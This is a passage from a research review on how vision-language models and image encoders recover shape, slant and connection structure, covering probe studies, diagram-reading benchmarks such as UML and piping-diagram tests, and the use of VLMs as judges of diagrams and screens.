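People and VLMs did much better than the encoders. On 500 of the fogged-mirror pictures, people chose the object from ten names, nine of them wrong answers that image classifiers had scored as plausible. GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash received the same options. The table covers the 498 pictures for which both models gave usable data on every question.

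| Viewer | Isolated shape (%) | Fogged mirror (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 69.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 79.6 | 51.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.4 | 79.3 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash still recognised 84% of the objects it had recognised as isolated shapes, and GPT-6 Luna still recognised 59%. Given the same ten options, seven encoders scored between 3.8% and 30.2%.

Both models also did worse at identifying the scene than they did on a clear view of it. GPT-6 Luna fell from 92.6% to 54.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 90.2% to 66.1%, so the scene does not seem to have simply drawn their attention away from the object. If one interpretation crowded out the other, a model should recognise the scene more often when it misses the object. There is a slight sign of this, as GPT-6 Luna identified the scene in 58% of the pictures where it missed the object and 51% of those where it got the object right,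 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 75% and 64%. But the questions about objects and scenes were separate requests, so even this difference does not show that one answer interfered with the other.

The comparison favours the models over people because the models' prompt told them to look for the structure and ignore unrelated content, while the survey asked people only what object they saw. People might score higher with the same advice. However, both models again ran at low reasoning settings, which may have lowered their scores.

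The human data are also limited. They come from 51 completed surveys, and the researchers could not verify that 51 different people filled them in. Each picture received three to 11 answers. Everyone recognised the object in 188 of the 500 pictures and nobody did in 31, but as few as three wrong answers is weak evidence that an object is unrecognisable. There are no human scores for the isolated shapes, so we cannot tell whether the fog and scene lowered people's scores more or less than the models'. The pictures are synthetic and have only one level of fog. The providers can also change the models behind the names "GPT-6 Luna" and "Gemini 3.8 Flash".

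### Does scale close the gap?

"Scale" means different things in these studies. Lonnqvist and colleagues found that training on more pictures helped a lot. Baranwal and colleagues found that larger models did no better on silhouettes, although the open models they tested could name few of the creatures even in colour. GestaltBench compares successive releases from the same company, which may differ in size, data, training and image processing at once.

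Newer releases did not reliably do better on GestaltBench. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 21.9%, up from 19.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.5 averaged 15.6%, down from 22.3% for GPT-5.1, although it was slightly better at ordinary animal photographs. More than half of GPT-5.5's decline came from animals drawn with text characters, where accuracy fell from 44.6% to 0.9%. Such a large drop on one kind of picture looks more like a side effect of a particular change than a general loss of shape perception, but Pu and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

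The effect of the training method is also hard to separate from the effect of the amount of data. The networks that do best on visual anagrams learned from captions or from unlabelled pictures, and such networks usually train on far more pictures than those that learn from labels. DINOv2, for example, trained on 142 million, over 100 times as many as the standard ImageNet set contains. Lonnqvist and colleagues suggest that the content of the pictures may matter more than their number. Photographers prefer unobstructed views, so internet photographs may expose a model to fewer partly hidden objects than a person sees in daily life.

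Whether people or models score higher also depends on which models are tested. On the fogged mirrors, people scored far higher than the encoders but lower than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Most of the networks in the contour experiment were pure vision models, and the only VLM was the one that came close to people. The test conditions for people varied too. They saw the fragmented outlines for 200 milliseconds and the anagrams for 750, and chose from a short list both times, whereas in GestaltBench they had to supply the answer themselves.

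These differences cannot fully explain the gap on hidden words, where people scored ten times as high as the best VLM. The task itself may be harder for models. A shape in the fogged mirror has a visible edge where clear glass meets fogged glass, but to read a word formed by ornaments on a bench, the viewer has to group separate objects into letters without such an edge. Pu and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Luna or Gemini 3.8 Flash, so it is unclear whether these newer models can read such words or whether their success depends on having an edge to follow.

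## Whether structure is lost in the image encoder or in the answer

When a VLM gives the wrong name for a silhouette, the image encoder may have failed to capture the shape, or the language model may not have used the information the encoder captured. Baranwal and colleagues attribute the failures on their silhouettes to the encoder, but several other groups have found good visual information inside models that answer badly. The fix depends on the cause, because a better encoder does little for a model that doesn't use the information its current encoder provides.

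Part of the disagreement is over what it means for a model to "recover" structure. It can mean that the model's features contain the information, so that they differ reliably between, say, a teapot and a kettle. It can mean that the language model uses the information, so that changing it would change the answer. Or it can mean that the answer describes the structure correctly. A correct answer doesn't prove that the language model used the information, since Utintu and colleagues' models could often give a good answer without the sketch.

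### What a linear probe can show

Most evidence about what is present comes from linear probes. The researcher runs labelled pictures through a model, without changing the model, and records the features at one layer. Researchers usually average the features of all the patches into a single list $h$. The probe then gives each possible answer $k$ a score,

$$s_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k,$$

and picks the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts only the weights $w_k$ and the constants $b_k$, and the test uses new pictures. To predict a number, such as an angle, the probe uses a single weighted sum of the same kind.

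A probe with enough features can score above chance by luck, so a careful experiment repeats the training with shuffled labels. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) did this 1,000 times per probe and marked the real scores that beat 95% of the shuffled runs.

Even a very accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. The probe is trained on the researcher's labels, which the language model never receives. For example, an encoder's features might show how well focused a photograph is without this affecting the name the model gives. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change it inside the model and check whether the answer changes too.

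A poor probe score is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract, or averaging the patches may have blurred it. Averaging is a particular concern for structure because structure depends on where things are.

### Comparing the encoder, the connector and the answer

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the encoder and connector of several open VLMs and compared the probes' results with the models' written answers. The table gives some of their results as percentages.

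| Task | Model | Encoder probe | Connector probe | Written answer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | InstructBLIP 7B | 92.2 | 94.0 | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| Dog breeds | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 90.4 | 87.2 | 31.0 | 6.6 |
| Counting one to four objects | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 94.4 | 95.7 | 81.2 | 25 |
| Above, below, left or right | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 49.8 | 49.8 | 37.6 | 25 |
| Above, below, left or right | LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.5 | 49.0 | 74.0 | 25 |

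For birds and dogs, the information reached the language model but mostly didn't reach the answer. With InstructBLIP, a probe on the language model's output features still identified 60.7% of the birds, so some of the loss came at the last step. The comparison favours the probes, though, because they had learned from labelled examples of these species. Only 0.17% of the examples in LLaVA's fine-tuning data concerned dog breeds, so the language model may never have learned which name goes with which features. A larger language model, with 34 billion parameters, raised LLaVA-NeXT's score on dogs from 31.0% to 49.4%.

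Chandhok and colleagues conclude that spatial relations are different because the encoder loses them, but the last row of the table contradicts this. LLaVA-1.5 13B answered 74% of the spatial questions correctly, and it receives the picture only through its encoder. It can't have answered from expectation, because a language model without the picture scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing. The encoder must therefore have passed on information about position that the probe missed, perhaps because the probe averaged the patches.

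Two other papers suggest that a language model can do some of the visual processing. *Blinded by Language* (2025) reports that VLMs trail their own encoders by 10 to 15% on object recognition but do considerably better on counting and relations. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) reports that when part of the information exchange between patches was disabled in three encoders, the language models largely made up for it.

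Chandhok and colleagues also tested pictures without surface detail, and where the loss occurred depended on the type of picture. When they replaced photographs with edge maps, InstructBLIP's connector probe kept 87% of its accuracy and its written answers kept 84%, so nearly all the loss occurred before the language model. With silhouettes on a white background, the probe kept 60% of its accuracy (falling from 78.5% to 46.9% correct) and the answers kept only 32% (falling from 60.0% to 19.4%), so both stages seem to lose information from silhouettes.

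Other experiments place the loss mainly in the language model. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested VLMs on simple geometric tasks, such as counting the points where two lines cross. Probes on the image encoders of two small models solved two of these tasks at least 99.47% of the time, although VLMs often failed the same tasks.

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) explored the cause in *Hidden in plain sight: VLMs overlook their visual representations* by comparing open VLMs with direct readouts of their encoders. They used six tasks that depend on vision, such as judging depth and finding the point in one picture that matches a marked point in another. The VLMs often did little better than guessing, while the readouts did much better.

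The researchers then tested three explanations:

1. The visual features might deteriorate on their way through the model. Fu and colleagues probed every layer and found about the same accuracy as in the encoder.
2. The wording of the question might be at fault. Learned additions to the prompt helped a little, and the benefit levelled off after one to five of them.
3. The language model might be making poor use of the features. Fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the connector, and the original answers resembled those of a model that could not see the picture.

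This is good evidence that the information was present but the models made little use of it. The fine-tuning comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the language model is usually by far the largest part of a VLM and so has the most capacity to learn.

### Slant from texture

Judging the slant of a dotted surface involves no object names, so missing vocabulary cannot explain a failure. In Zhang and colleagues' pictures, two flat dotted surfaces meet at a fold, which forms either a ridge or a valley. The pattern of dots corresponds directly to the optical slant, $\sigma$. The true angle of the surface, or physical slant, is

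$$\rho = \sigma - s\,\frac{F}{4},$$

where $F$ is the field of view in degrees and $s$ is 1 for a ridge and −1 for a valley. With an optical slant of 45° and a field of view of 40°, for example, the physical slant is 35° for a ridge and 55° for a valley. The dots near one point are therefore not enough to work out the physical slant.

The researchers scored their probes with $R^2$, on which 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a probe could read optical slant almost perfectly after the encoder's first layer ($R^2$ = 0.99), but physical slant only poorly (0.33). Physical slant was easiest to read just past the middle of the encoder (0.88). It was still readable in the visual tokens that the language model receives, with an $R^2$ of 0.83 in Qwen2.5-VL and 0.89 in both LLaVA-1.5 and PaliGemma.

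The written answers were much worse. In a test of 12 VLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, no model's answers had an $R^2$ above 0.16, and the average was 0.04. The models often repeated the same few numbers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered exactly −45° for 301 of the 400 pictures, and Qwen3.6-35B answered exactly 0° for 274. LLaVA-1.5 and PaliGemma were among the 12, and a direct comparison shows that the slant was present in what their language models received but missing from their answers. Nobody outside the companies can probe GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7, so their poor answers do not show whether the slant was lost in the image encoder or in the answer.

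Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on text does little to make a model's numerical answers vary smoothly with a picture. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the models were also close to chance at telling ridges from valleys, even when six of the open families only had to choose between the two words. Switching off single attention heads in two Qwen models did not restore graded answers.

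Information can also be lost inside the language model. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information useful for separating objects from their surroundings builds up over the first two-thirds of the layers and then drops steeply. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar drop in Chameleon, a model that processes pictures and text in the same network. Physical slant was easy to read until the last layer, where $R^2$ fell to 0.07. The last layers prepare the next word, so they may discard whatever does not affect it.

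Models seem to use visual information better when they have a word for what they see. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that models did substantially better with named shapes than with unnamed ones, although probes found enough information about both. Teaching the models made-up names for new shapes closed much of the gap. These results fit Eppel and colleagues' finding that VLMs match familiar shapes better than abstract ones, and they suggest that the information is lost in the language model rather than the encoder.

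### When expectation fills the gap

When a model gets little from a picture but still has to answer, it often gives a common or familiar answer. Of the wrong names that open models gave for Pokémon silhouettes, 79.2% belonged to the first generation, the oldest and best known, which makes up only 19.6% of the set. Baranwal and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere, with models answering "Afghan hound" more than 17,800 times on the silhouettes of objects and animals, and "American crow" more than 9,000 times on the birds.

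Baranwal and colleagues take this as evidence that the encoder failed and the language model defaulted to familiar names, but they did not probe the encoders. A language model that failed to use good features from the encoder would produce the same errors. A limited vocabulary may also contribute, since a model that can name few later Pokémon would rarely give their names by mistake. Comparing these errors with those on colour pictures, and with answers to a blank picture, would show how much of the pattern comes from losing surface detail.

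Slightly altered objects are a better test of whether a model answers from expectation, because the usual answer is wrong. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, made pictures such as a puma with five legs, an Adidas-style shoe with four stripes, and a chessboard with an extra row. Five proprietary VLMs, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. Across all the altered pictures, they were right 17.05% of the time and gave the usual answer 75.70% of the time. On questions about animals' legs, they were right 2.12% of the time. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

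These percentages do not show whether the models overlooked the extra leg or saw it and answered "four" anyway. Two other results favour the second explanation. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the altered picture lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points, even though the stripes were as visible as before. A linear probe on image encoders also got 95.26% of the leg counts right. The probe is weaker evidence than it looks, because it must have used encoders from other, open models. It also might have learned to detect traces of editing instead of counting legs, since an image generator had added the extra leg to each animal.

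A model's expectations can come from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues made grids in which the number of dots or strokes in each cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models counted that cell correctly 22.44% of the time, and 43.45% of their answers were the number that would have fit the pattern.

A paired test, which changes one property of an image and holds the rest fixed, is a good way to detect such answers. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) uses such tests on well-known visual illusions. A reliable model should change its answer when an edit changes the correct answer and keep it otherwise, but many models gave the same answer in both cases. The paper lists poor visual features, low resolution and the language model's priors among the possible causes. A paired test can show that an answer doesn't depend on the changed property, but not which part of the model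 is responsible.

Models do not always answer with what they expect to see. In an example from *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025), a model called an oddly coloured bearskin hat "rainbow" instead of the usual "black", and the image patches that most influenced its answer were on the hat. A large area of unusual colour may be harder to overlook than one extra leg.

### What shifts models towards structure

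Researchers have tried to improve how models use structure by intervening during training, inside the model and at answer time. The effects vary greatly in size and in what they suggest about the cause.

| Change | Measure | Before | After | Where it places the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on line drawings first (small classifier) | Accuracy on line drawings | 16.7% | 29.5% | Encoder |
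| Learned steering tokens (Qwen3.5-9B) | Choosing coarse structure over fine detail | 63.1% with the best prompt | 99.3% | Mainly the encoder |
| Fine-tuning on labelled slants (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) | Average error in physical slant | 48.3° | 4.7° | Mainly the answer |
| Removing backgrounds (five VLMs) | Accuracy on altered objects | 17.1% | 38.1% | Both |
| Image tools (o4-mini) | Accuracy on altered objects | 23.2% | 25.1% | Unclear |

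*Learning More by Seeing Less* (Li, Liu and Lee, 2025) trained a small network on line drawings made from photographs, then on the colour photographs themselves. The network recognised 73.6% of colour photographs, compared with 68.8% for one trained on colour alone, but it also had an extra stage of training. A different network gained only about one point on the much larger ImageNet collection. With ten categories, the small network still recognised fewer than a third of the line drawings after colour training. A network trained only on line drawings recognised 62.6%, so most of that ability disappeared during the colour training. The study did not test a VLM, so it shows only that training can change how well an encoder-like network handles line drawings.

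Gavrikov and colleagues (2026) added 32 steering tokens, which are learned lists of numbers, to the picture's patches as they entered the encoder of an existing VLM, and left the rest of the model unchanged. Probes read the left and right cues with 96 to 99% accuracy, and prompts control these cues almost perfectly. The probes reached at most 72% on coarse structure and fine detail, which prompts shift only a little. This pattern suggests that prompts fail when the encoder does not make a cue easy to read. The steering tokens overcame this for coarse structure in both models tested, and they worked with categories absent from their training.

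The tokens also pass into the language model, where they act like part of the prompt, so their effect may not come entirely from the encoder. Each cue needs its own set of tokens, and steering towards the red or blue part of a picture remained difficult. Choosing the right cue is also less demanding than understanding an arrangement.

The clearest evidence that structure is lost in the answer comes from fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 2,000 labelled pictures of slanted surfaces. The model's accuracy at telling ridges from valleys rose from 50% to 96.8%, above the human average of 86%. Probes had already found the slant in the original model, so the training mostly taught it to report the slant. The experiment does not show whether the training helps with other kinds of structure.

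Removing the background from Vo and colleagues' images of altered objects, such as a five-legged puma, more than doubled accuracy. They argue that the background prompts the model to give the familiar answer. But the puma is still recognisable without the grass and could itself prompt that answer, so the encoder may also have registered the legs better. Chandhok and colleagues' results support this, since a plain black background raised the score of a probe on LLaVA-NeXT's encoder by 10.8 points and the score of the model's answers by 4.8.

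On a subset of the altered pictures, accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer, then declined. The models set their own reasoning length, so the decline may be partly because they reasoned longer about harder pictures. Tools for cropping and enlarging the picture raised o4-mini's accuracy by just 1.9 points, but it used them on only 29.66% of the questions. Its accuracy rose steadily with the time it spent using them, so the small average gain reflects how rarely it used the tools more than how much they could help.

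In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the deeper layers of VLMs often attend to the right part of a picture even when the answer is wrong. Highlighting that part improved accuracy in four model families without any training. This supports the view that the models had located the evidence but not used it.

For pictures hidden in scenes, like those in GestaltBench, the opposite treatment, shrinking the picture, can work. *SemVink* (2025) reports that VLMs reached human-level performance when a program did this first. Shrinking removes much of the surface detail and leaves the large shape spread over fewer tokens. The models could evidently recognise the hidden content, but not at the picture's original size.

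## Diagrams: reading connections rather than labels

The results on silhouettes and odd textures may not apply to diagrams, because diagrams have almost no texture and VLMs from 2024 matched plain black-and-white shapes well.

The usual reply is that models use other shortcuts in place of texture. Diagrams contain text labels and standard symbols, follow familiar layouts, and mostly show things that are true. A model that knows what krill and whales are can tell which eats the other without looking at the arrow between them. If models work this way, they will read most diagrams correctly but get unusual connections wrong, and those are the ones a checker needs to catch.

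### A relief valve on the wrong side

Suppose a pipe runs from a tank, T-1, through a hand-operated valve, V-2, to a reactor. A branch leads to a relief valve, PSV-3, which opens by itself when the pressure gets too high. In the safe design, the branch leaves the pipe between T-1 and V-2. In the altered drawing, it leaves the pipe just after V-2, so closing V-2 cuts the tank off from its relief valve.

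| Safe drawing | Altered drawing |
|---|---|
| T-1 to PSV-3 | V-2 to PSV-3 |
| T-1 to V-2 | T-1 to V-2 |
| V-2 to reactor | V-2 to reactor |

The two drawings have the same symbols and labels, and almost the same layout. To notice the fault, a VLM judge has to follow the pipe from the tank and check whether it reaches the branch before the valve. A judge that relied on the labels would find a tank, a relief valve and the usual parts between them, and would probably answer that the tank has pressure protection.

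### Where the claim about labels comes from

Hou, Giledereli and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?*, argued that VLMs read the items in a diagram much better than the relations between them. They generated diagrams with two to nine items and arrows between random pairs, then asked nine models four-option multiple-choice questions about them. The models averaged 87.5% when identifying which text label was present, but only 58.9% when identifying which pair of items was connected. GPT-4o scored 99.2% and 76.6%.

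When the arrows joined only items with related meanings, the average score for connections rose to 70.9%. The models also did better on real science diagrams when a question about a relation required background knowledge (68.7%) than when it did not (60.0%). In a case study, the researchers removed the arrows from a food web and then replaced them with random ones. GPT-4o gave the same answers each time, but the case study covered only one diagram and two questions.

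The models Hou and colleagues tested evidently read many of the connections in diagrams and used background knowledge to fill some of the gaps. Knowledge is little help when the arrows are random, yet GPT-4o answered 76.6% of those questions correctly, about three times the score expected from guessing. Its score was only 6 points higher when the meanings were related. These results don't support the paper's stronger conclusion that success on diagrams is an illusion produced by background knowledge.

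*Chimera* (Chi, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up involving some of the same researchers, found the opposite order of difficulty. It tested 15 open VLMs on 1,500 diagrams from Wikipedia, and the models scored 80.6% on questions about items and 85.8% on questions about relations. The researchers take this as a sign that the models used background knowledge, since recognising items should be the easiest task. But the item questions may have been harder. One of them requires using a graph's key to find which colour represents a particular television channel.

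Chi and colleagues also replaced the diagrams with blank images. Some models did about as well without the diagram as with it, because they could infer answers from the wording of the questions and options. Chi and colleagues estimate this effect at about 15%, compared with 5% for background knowledge and 2% for memorised pictures. A model may therefore score well on a diagram test without reading either the labels or the connections.

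### Reversing an arrow and keeping the names

The best paired test so far uses UML class diagrams, in which boxes stand for parts of a program and arrows show how they relate. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo, 2026) pairs 6,000 diagrams that have the expected arrow, such as one showing that Dog inherits from Animal, with 6,000 that reverse the arrow but keep the same names, layout and question. It also includes tests on diagrams with three boxes and two reversed arrows.

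| Model | Expected arrow (%) | Arrow reversed (%) | Three boxes, arrows reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, average | 69 | 36 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 98 | 88 | 65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91 | 91 | 86 |

Making the pictures larger did not narrow the gap for the open models, so low resolution was probably not the cause. Cheng and colleagues checked whether the models could read arrows at all by replacing the names with initials, so that Dog and Animal became D and A. Four of the eight open models passed a basic test of reading names and arrows, but their average gap was still 33 points.

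A habit of answering "true" could explain part of this gap. In the paper's main example, the correct answer is "yes" for the expected arrow and "no" for the reversed one, so a model that always agreed would appear to follow the names. The test with initials doesn't rule this out, because the pass mark for reading arrows was 50%, which a model could reach by always answering "true".

GPT-5.4 did equally well with both arrow directions, which is good evidence that it read the arrow in the simplest diagrams. It scored lower with three boxes, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the return of the bias. But they had no three-box diagrams with the expected arrows for comparison, so the extra box and arrow may simply have made the task harder.

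*ERUnderstand* (2026) tests whether VLMs read the connections in a diagram rather than its labels. It uses diagrams of database designs, keeps the connections, and either replaces the labels with random four-letter strings or shuffles them among the parts. It reports that most VLMs rely heavily on linguistic patterns. Random strings may also be harder to read than words, so some of the errors could come from misread labels.

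Models can overlook part of a drawing even when no label misleads them. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026) describes a problem in which stops inside a cylinder limit a piston's movement. The VLM missed the stops in the diagram and solved the more usual problem of a piston that moves freely. This is one example, but the error is similar to the one in the valve drawing, because the model's answer would have been reasonable for a different picture.

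### Recovering connections without seeing the lines

The valve example would appear on a piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows a plant's equipment, pipes and controls. *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs* (Zhu, Duong and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of using Gemini 3 Pro to list the connections in two such drawings. In the first, the model listed the connections from the drawing itself. In the second, it extracted the equipment tags, and a separate copy of the model inferred the connections from those tags without access to the drawing. The table shows the average percentage of connections recovered over ten runs.

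| Information available when listing connections | Smaller drawing, 53 connections (%) | Larger drawing, 101 connections (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing | 55.6 | 58.9 |
| Drawing and process overview | 60.0 | 66.6 |
| Tags, without design rules | 50.2 | 37.8 |
| Tags, process overview and design rules | 80.6 | 74.1 |

The model recovered more connections from the tags and design rules, without seeing the lines, than it did from the drawing alone. The rules explain much of this, since without them the model did worse with the tags than with the drawing. Zhu and colleagues did not test the drawing and the rules together, so their experiment doesn't show whether seeing the lines would have helped once the model had the rules. It also covers only two drawings and one model.

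Even so, it shows why a good score on a correct drawing is weak evidence that a model read the lines. With the altered valve drawing, the method that doesn't use the picture could not detect that the branch had moved. It would probably return the safe arrangement, and any later check of that output would reveal no fault.

That matters for automatic checks like those Schulze Balhorn, Seijsener and colleagues (2025) propose in *Rule-based autocorrection of Piping and Instrumentation Diagrams (P&IDs) on graphs*. They note that engineers check these diagrams by eye, although a project can have thousands of pages, and they offer 33 rules that a program can apply to the list of connections. A rule that no closable valve may separate a tank from its relief valve would catch the fault if the connections came from a machine-readable design file, but not if a model had filled them in from the tags.

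### Following a line without helpful labels

A judge might miss the moved branch because it relies on labels, but it might also be unable to follow the pipe. An earlier paper, *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025), tested whether models could tell which component a wire on a circuit board led to. In one version, every wire had its own colour, so a model could find the answer by matching the colours at its two ends. Another version removed that shortcut by making all the wires the same colour.

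*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simplified the task by removing all crossings and placing coloured dots along each wire for the model to list in order. Gemini 3 Flash got the whole sequence right 76.7% of the time, GPT-5.4 51.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 12.5%. Between 40% and 54% of each model's errors were jumps, in which the model started on the right wire then switched to a neighbouring one.

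In the next test, which used a single spiral, packing the turns more tightly barely changed people's accuracy, from 100% to 98.6%, but reduced GPT-5.4's from 94.7% to 20.3% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 96.0% to 48.3%. Linear probes on Qwen3-VL-8B suggest that some of the information needed to follow a line is already weak in the image encoder. Adding two neighbouring paths reduced one probe's accuracy at predicting the line's next dot from 57.0% to 36.6%, while another probe still identified the current dot every time.

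Models also struggle when lines cross. In *TraversalBench* (2026), Petrova, Chen and Soljačić asked models to list the markers along one continuous line that might cross itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.3% of the sequences completely right, GPT-5.4 got 78.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 12.8%. Accuracy dropped sharply at the first crossing, where the model had to choose which way the line continued. In a separate test, models generally did better when the path ran from left to right than from right to left, so a familiar layout helps even when the task involves no subject knowledge.

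More reasoning helped on hard examples, but it also left many unanswered. GPT-5.4 Pro answered only 60.4% of them, though 95.2% of those answers were correct. For a judge, failing to answer is safer than approving a faulty drawing, provided that someone then checks the drawing.

### Whole diagrams and the newest models

A checker usually has to read many connections at once. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knossos and Ariadne*, tested this in October 2026 with 1,200 computer-generated diagrams, asking each model to list every item and every connection. They scored connections with

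$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of reported connections that are correct and $R$ is the share of actual connections that the model reported. GPT-5.6 scored 96.8% on items and Claude Opus 5 scored 97.4%. Their scores on connections were lower and varied widely by type of diagram:

| Diagram | GPT-4o (%) | Claude Opus 5 (%) | GPT-5.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural processes | 43.1 | 96.5 | 89.6 |
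| Workflows | 46.8 | 85.6 | 80.5 |
| Map routes | 67.0 | 77.5 | 86.6 |
| Circuits | 30.5 | 56.9 | 77.0 |
| Food webs | 16.8 | 54.7 | 61.9 |
| Networks | 43.3 | 51.1 | 91.0 |
| Average | 41.2 | 70.4 | 81.1 |

Connections are still harder to read than items, but GPT-5.6 scored about twice as high as GPT-4o. The remaining errors seem to come largely from crowding. GPT-5.6 scored 94.4% on simple diagrams and 76.8% on difficult ones, which generally had more connections and crossings. The direction of the arrows made almost no difference. The model did worst on food webs, where background knowledge ought to help. That would be surprising if it answered mainly from labels, though food webs also have especially dense connections.

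Guo and colleagues did not test the same diagrams with neutral or misleading labels, so a correct answer could come from reading the lines or from guessing likely links from the labels. They also tested 162 real diagrams from a set introduced in *TopoAgent* (2026). GPT-5.6 scored 80.3% on diagrams with mainly one-way arrows and 68.7% on network diagrams, where most links have no single direction.

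Training can make models much better at reading connections. A small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, went from 46.1% to 91.6% on the generated diagrams after training on 18,000 similar ones and listing the connections a few items at a time. It reached only 68.6% and 53.2% on the real diagrams, so much of the improvement did not carry over.

An average score can also hide the error that matters. If a model read a plant drawing with 53 connections and got only one wrong, by reporting the relief valve in its usual place instead of where it was drawn, its $F_1$ score would still be 98%.

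In *Beyond Pixels*, Ma, Tian and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a judge. They asked six VLMs to check 60 real electrical schematics from a power company for ten kinds of fault, such as a missing ground or a break in a circuit. ChatGPT-5 passed five of the ten checks, two models passed one each, and the other three passed none. Random answers to a two-option question would be right about half the time, so scores near zero suggest a consistent error, such as approving every faulty drawing, rather than the near-chance performance the paper describes. Separate results for faulty and correct drawings would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't report them.

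Giving the models a list of connections taken from the design file, with a program to check it, raised the average from 12% to 47%. Even with this help, no model found the break in a circuit. The program that builds the list joins line ends that are close together, so it may have closed the break.

Other work on circuits suggests that models have trouble with connections. *Enhancing Large Language Model-Based Systems for End-to-End Circuit Analysis Problem Solving* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reversed the polarity of a voltage source or invented connections in textbook diagrams. *CIRCUIT* (2025) reports that models understood circuits better when they also received the connections as text. *Circuit-MLLM* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 struggled with densely routed wires. None of these findings comes from tests that changed the wiring while keeping the labels.

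### Charts and geometric figures

The evidence on charts does not separate structure from labels either. *Losing the Plot* (2025) found that versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Sonnet did well on clean charts and much worse on damaged or partly covered ones. Such damage can make both labels and plotted shapes harder to read.

A model may also read a geometry figure correctly but get the problem wrong because it reasons badly. *CVIF* (2026) used problems that depend mainly on the figure and found that adding a written description raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy from 53.7% to 58.6%. Four smaller models also improved, by 1.8 to 5.9 points. If the descriptions were accurate, most of the errors came from reasoning, but mistakes in the descriptions would have made the gains smaller. *Lost in Perception* (2026) proposes a cleaner comparison of the model's answers from the figure, from the question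 alone, and from a description with no perceptual errors.

*Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts*, by Wang and Varma, uses a test without labels. Each item has six simple figures, five of which share a property such as parallel lines or a hole, and the task is to pick the odd one out. American adults scored 85.1%, while the best version of CLIP scored 37.8% and DINOv2, trained without captions, scored 48.9%. Wang and Varma chose each encoder's answer by comparing its features for the six figures, so the result doesn't show how a complete VLM would answer. The difference between CLIP and DINOv2 is only about five test items.

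### Do silhouette results predict diagram results?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 named more Pokémon silhouettes than any other model in Baranwal and colleagues' tests, but came last of six models at following wires. A good silhouette score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can trace a connection, though we can't tell from one model how the two abilities relate in general.

Naming a silhouette is also a different task from reading a diagram, because it means recognising one object from its outline. The items in a diagram are usually labelled, and the hard part is following the thin lines between them. The effect of clutter seems to carry over to diagrams better than the effect of losing texture, because neighbouring lines make a path harder to follow, just as irrelevant texture made shapes harder to match.

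Nobody appears to have tested VLM judges on pairs of drawings that, like the valve example, differ in one connection but have the same labels. Such a test would need to include correct drawings, since a judge that rejected everything would catch every fault. It would also need versions with neutral labels, to show whether a judge that missed the fault was relying on the labels or had failed to trace the line.

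## Screens: judging an interface by its layout and state

The meaning of a screen, like that of a diagram, depends on which label goes with which shape, but a screen also changes with almost every click. A VLM judge checking an agent's work has to identify the layout, the current state and the effect of the agent's last action.

### What the judge has to work out

Layout shows which control belongs to which item. In a list of files, each row may have its own "Remove" button, and only the button's position beside a file shows which file it removes. One control can also have parts that do different things. *VISUALSKILL* (2026), which gives agents illustrated guides to software, describes a text field beside its drop-down arrow. Agents told to "click the dropdown" often click the wrong part.

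An interface's state includes what is selected, disabled or hidden behind another window, and the visual differences that show it may be very small. *See, Think, Act* (2025) reports that agents still have difficulty telling whether a switch is on or off. A model that sees the switch clearly may still get this wrong if it doesn't know which position means "on". *GUI Knowledge Bench* (2025) tests this kind of knowledge about controls, layouts and states.

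Colours, icons and wording usually match an interface's layout and state, but not always. Suppose an application normally highlights the safe button in a dialogue and leaves the risky one plain, but the dialogue for deleting a selected file has a bright blue "Delete" button and a plain "Cancel" button. An agent that should have kept the file clicks "Delete".

| What the judge needs to know | What settles it | Usual cue |
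|---|---|---|
| What the clicked button does | The action the application attaches to it | Its label, colour or icon |
| Which file it affects | The file selected when the dialogue opened | The highlighted row |
| Whether the agent could have cancelled | Whether "Cancel" was enabled | Black text instead of grey |
| Whether the file is gone | The contents of the folder | A missing row or a message |

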